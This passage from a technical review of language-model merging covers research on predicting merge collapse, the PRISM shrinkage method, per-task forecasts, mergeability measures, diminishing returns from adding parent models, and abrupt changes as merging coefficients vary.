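Here Ī is the average interference over the network's feed-forward weights, and c is a coefficient that multiplies the averaged task vector. The formula treats each parent's change as a shared useful part plus independent random noise. Averaging K parents divides the variance of the noise by K, and multiplying by c scales the result.

Lee and colleagues call a merge destructive if its average score on six benchmarks falls more than 10 points below the base model's, or if its perplexity exceeds 100. Of 22 merges from four model families, seven were destructive and the other 15 stayed within a point of the base model or beat it. The predictive score exceeded a threshold of 1.9 × 10⁻³ for five of the seven destructive merges and none of the others. The table shows some examples. PRISM is the team's repair method, explained below.

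| Parents | Score × 10³ | Base model | Merge | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: maths, code | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: maths, finance | 0.653 | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: code, code with instructions | 0.190 | 68.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B: maths, chat | 0.228 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: R1-Distill, Tulu-3 | 0.089 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: eight short fine-tunes | 0.003 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

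The team made 14 predictions before testing the merges, and 12 were correct. Nine of the 14 merges were harmless, so always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times. Both errors were collapses that the score failed to predict (second and third rows of the table).

In the third row, the parents are a coding model and its instruction-tuned version. Both differ from the base model in almost the same way, so the variance between them is small. With two parents, the default c is 0.5, and the merge applies only half of the average change. The merged model therefore lands roughly halfway between the base model and its parents, where it evidently performs badly. A measure of disagreement between the parents can't detect this kind of failure. An ordinary average would have landed between the parents and might well have worked.

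Disagreement between the parents may not be why the score works. The total size of the changes, ignoring whether the parents agreed, separated destructive from harmless merges about as well. The share of interference that came from opposite signs was misleading, since it was highest (0.72) in the harmless merge of eight short fine-tunes, whose changes were tiny. Four of the five collapses that the score caught also involved a Qwen coding model, and all 28 public pairs without a coding model that the team screened scored below half the threshold. For public models, the score has therefore mostly identified one heavily trained family of parents.

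An experiment with two specially built parents gives better evidence that size matters. Lee and colleagues continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and, separately, on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, and merging the parents was still harmless after a billion tokens each. Training each on another billion tokens at five times the learning rate improved both in their own fields, but merging them then brought the merged model's average score down to 35.8, compared with 56.1 for the base model, as the team had predicted.

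PRISM averages the task vectors and then shrinks each averaged change by an amount λ, setting changes smaller than λ to zero. With λ = 0.03, for example, a change of 0.05 becomes 0.02 and a change of 0.02 disappears. Each layer gets its own λ,

λ = √(2Ī log n)

where n is the number of weights in the layer and Ī is now that layer's average interference. For layers of this size, λ is about six times the typical disagreement between the parents. Hardly any changes are that large, so a safety rule keeps the largest 0.1%. PRISM switches itself off when little of the interference comes from opposite signs, which is why it didn't help in the two collapses that the score missed.

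On the maths and code merge, PRISM raised the average score from 49.5 to 67.8, but the base model scored 68.0 without any merging. PRISM prevents a collapse mainly by merging very little. Its change to the weights was only 2.2% as long as the change from plain averaging, and multiplying the plain-averaging change by 0.022 gave a score of 68.1. PRISM did better than the base model at coding (65.9% against 62.8% on one test, or about five more problems), but it solved only 30.2% of a set of hard maths problems, against 53.6% for the maths parent.

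### Forecasting the damage to each task

A score for the whole merge doesn't reveal which task will suffer. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, forecast the damage to each task, and even to each example. Suppose one adds parent B's task vector τ_B, with coefficient α, to parent A. If z_A stands for the model's outputs on task A's inputs, then

z_A(θ_A + ατ_B) ≈ z_A(θ_A) + αJ_A(θ_A)τ_B

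The last term is a directional derivative, which measures how fast the outputs change as the weights start to move from θ_A in the direction of B's changes. Computing it requires parent A and some unlabelled inputs, but not the merged model.

Hidekel and Raviv tested this on CLIP models fine-tuned on six image tasks, using all 30 ordered pairs of tasks and 256 images per task. At α = 0.2, the predicted accuracy was off by 0.13 percentage points on average, compared with 0.26 when assuming no change. At α = 0.4, the errors were 0.30 and 0.60. The effects are small because few answers change at such low coefficients. The forecast is more useful for identifying which answers change. At α = 0.2, it found 82% of the changed answers, and 79% of the changes it predicted occurred. The drop in accuracy at α = 0.4 had a correlation of 0.75 with the forecast, but only 0.12 with the cosine similarity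 of the task vectors.

A complete merge moves the weights much further, and the forecast gets worse because the slope changes along the way. In a hypothetical example, an output equals 10 − 8s², where s runs from 0 at parent A to 1 at the merged model. The slope at the start is zero, so a forecast from there predicts no change, but the output falls by 8. The slopes at s = 0.25 and s = 0.75 are −4 and −12, and their average of −8 matches the actual change exactly.

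The same remedy worked on real merges, although the second reading requires running a partly merged model. The table gives the average error in forecast accuracy, in percentage points.

| Merging method | One reading, at parent A | Two readings on the path |
|---|---|---|
| RegMean | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| TIES | 11.8 | 3.2 |

The forecast depends heavily on where the slope is taken. With the slope at parent A, the predicted change in the outputs has an average cosine of 0.95 with the real change. With the slope at the base model, the cosine falls to 0.12, so the prediction points in an almost unrelated direction. The drop seems to come from moving back along parent A's own task vector. Distance alone doesn't explain it, because random points equally far from parent A gave almost as good a forecast as parent A itself. The slopes turn away from their original direction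 within about the first 20 steps of fine-tuning. This may also help to explain why Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' straight-line approximation around the base model lost so much accuracy.

Hidekel and Raviv used the slopes to adjust the coefficients of existing merges. This raised the accuracy of an eight-task RegMean merge from 80.7% to 82.7%, and that of a 20-task merge from 71.1% to 77.3%. On the six-task set, the same procedure with slopes from the base model made the merge 3.8 points worse than the unadjusted one. For language models, they ran only small pilots with LoRA adapters. The forecast ranked changes in loss on given text but did not predict which freely written answers would get worse, so it isn't yet a test for collapse in a chatbot.

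### Why the studies seem to disagree

Cao and colleagues found that weights barely predict collapse, while Lee and colleagues predict it from weights alone. The two teams measured different things, which explains most of the apparent conflict.

All four of Cao and colleagues' weight measures are ratios or angles, so they would stay the same if every task vector became ten times as long, whereas Lee and colleagues' score would rise tenfold. That score ranged over a factor of more than 2,000 in Lee and colleagues' merges. The task vectors of parents that all had similar fine-tuning on GLUE tasks presumably differ much less in length, so length would be less useful for telling those parents apart. In all three studies, angles and signs predicted little.

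The teams also define failure differently. Suppose the base model scores 40% on a task, the parent scores 80% and the merge scores 40%. Cao and colleagues would say the merge has lost half of the parent's performance, while Lee and colleagues would call it harmless. Someone who wants to keep the parents' skills needs the stricter standard, which Lee and colleagues' score doesn't test for.

Researchers disagree about whether some models are simply bad to merge. *Will it Merge?* (2026) treats mergeability as a trait of a single model's changes: how reliably what it has learned survives merging with various partners. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that it also depends on the partner and the merging method. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and calculated 28 measures for each pair before merging. They predicted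 mergeability from a weighted sum of these measures, fitting the weights separately for each method, and tested the predictions on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

The predictions correlated at 0.45 to 0.70 with the merged models' accuracy relative to their parents, explaining between a fifth and a half of the variation. The most reliable measures compared the parents' gradients, the directions in which further training would move their weights. On average, two methods shared only 64% of their five most important measures, and the same measure could be a good sign for one method and a bad sign for another. This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' claim that the method hardly matters. But merging two image classifiers is easier than merging eight language models at once, where a few tasks may fail under any method.

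### Adding more parents

Merging more models brings diminishing returns in several experiments. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, set out to prove that this must happen. They start with the variance of the merged weight changes. If each parent's changes have variance σ² and any two parents have correlation ρ, an equal average of n parents has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

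With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.6 for two parents, 0.4 for four and 0.3 for eight, and it never falls below 0.2. Wang and colleagues infer from this that performance levels off too.

That step is doubtful, because a lower variance here means a smaller combined change to the base model, not necessarily a better one. If the parents were completely uncorrelated, the average change would shrink towards zero as n grew, and the merge would approach the base model. Yet the paper recommends using parents with low correlation to raise the limit.

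The limit it gives is n ≤ σ²(1 − ρ)/δ, where δ is supposed to be the smallest reduction in variance that justifies another parent. But the proof uses δ for the variance remaining above the minimum. In the example above, with δ = 0.01, the formula allows 80 parents. The reduction from adding the nth parent is 0.8/(n(n − 1)), though, which falls below 0.01 after the ninth.

Another argument concerns the region of weights around the merged model in which the loss stays within ε of its value there. Wang and colleagues assume that each parent i adds one direction to this region, with curvature λ_i, and estimate the region's width as

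w ≈ √(2ε (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_n))

If every parent adds the same amount to the sum, the width grows in proportion to 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, so each parent widens it less than the one before. But if the parents add 1, 3, 5 and 7 to the sum, the width grows by the same amount each time. Wang and colleagues suggest that later parents add directions of lower curvature, which would make their terms in the sum larger and could cancel the diminishing returns.

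The last argument counts the weights that merging changes and derives from this a number of parent models beyond which any more are redundant. The theorem is that further parents would do harm, but this argument shows at most that they would be useless.

The experiments are more informative than the proofs. Wang and colleagues used Model Swarms and an evolutionary search called GENOME to merge between two and ten LoRA adapters for a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. The table gives the Model Swarms results, averaged over five runs.

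| Adapters | Maths | Common sense | Coding | Recognising emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.1 | 64.9 | 43.5 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 70.4 | 43.5 | 34.6 |
| 6 | 15.6 | 69.8 | 43.3 | 34.8 |
| 8 | 15.3 | 68.8 | 43.9 | 35.3 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 69.6 | 43.5 | 35.9 |

In maths and common sense, nearly all the gain came from the third and fourth adapters, and the small declines afterwards were about as large as the variation between runs. Coding never improved, while emotion recognition kept improving slightly up to ten adapters. GENOME's results were similar.

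These declines can't be a limit of merging itself, because a search over ten adapters could always give six of them a coefficient of zero and recover the best merge of four. A search that does worse has either failed to find a good combination or overfitted its 200 search examples. Akiba and colleagues' search also did worse when they added eight irrelevant models. With fixed equal coefficients, however, each new parent does dilute the others. The useful number of parents therefore depends on the search and on what the extra parents have learned. Tam and colleagues' merges kept improving on unfamiliar pairings up to about ten parents.

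### Abrupt changes along the way

Performance often changes smoothly with the coefficient, which makes choosing one easy. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) describes blending an encoder that makes decisions in a single pass with its fine-tuned version. Accuracy rose from 72.9% at the original weights to 92.6% at the fine-tuned ones. The halfway blend scored 6.9 points above the average of those figures, and no blend did worse than the original.

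In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) averaged two versions of Qwen3, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. The difference between the versions was 7.9% of the length of the weight vector in the 4-billion-weight model and 3.8% in the 30-billion one, compared with about 0.6% in two earlier successful merges. Despite the larger differences, they found no collapse anywhere along the line between the two versions. Some blends gave shorter and more accurate answers than the reasoning version.

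But the change was uneven. Reasoning ability jumped when the reasoning parent's coefficient was between 0.6 and 0.7. For the larger model, the jump on one set of competition maths problems came between 0.60 and 0.63. Testing only 0.5 and 0.75 would have shown two quite different models, but not how narrow the transition was.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) reports a gradual change between the same kinds of parent model. As the coefficient rose, the main direction of variation in the model's internal representations followed it almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.974), and performance changed steadily too. A smooth change inside a model can still make its test scores change abruptly. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 0.6% of such problems. At 99% it solves 37%, and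 at 99.9% about 90%. This might explain some of the jump that Lan and colleagues saw, though they didn't test it.

Models that act in several stages seem to be more fragile when merged. *M2A* (2026) describes merging an agent with a reasoning model, each with 8 billion weights, by task arithmetic, SLERP, TIES and DARE. The merging coefficient did not reliably control the merged model's behaviour, which changed in sudden jumps and collapsed easily. An agent has to switch repeatedly between thinking, acting and reading the results, so slight damage from merging can make it fail at many points.

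Large weight changes also make collapse more sudden. In Lee and colleagues' merge of maths and coding models, the base model averaged 68.0 on the six benchmarks. Task arithmetic scored 49.5 with half of the average change and 28.8 with all of it. With the full change, the merged model could no longer solve any school maths problems. Another method, LEWIS, scored 67.6 with c = 0.3 but fell at least 19 points below the base model with c = 0.7.

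Where performance is smooth, a few tests can replace a long search. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, test each parent alone and each equal merge of two parents, then fit a quadratic formula to the scores. For two parents with scores s_A and s_B and an equal merge with score m, the prediction for a coefficient λ is

λs_A + (1 − λ)s_B + 4λ(1 − λ)(m − ½(s_A + s_B))

If the parents score 60 and 40 and their equal merge scores 56, the formula predicts 59.5 for a merge with a coefficient of 0.75 for the better parent. For eight parents, the method needs 36 tests, one for each parent and one for each of the 28 pairs. It accurately predicted the performance of untested merges of several parents in two model architectures, which suggests that performance often changes smoothly with the coefficients. But a quadratic can't follow a jump as narrow as the one between 0.60 and 0.63, so the merge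 the method recommends still needs testing.
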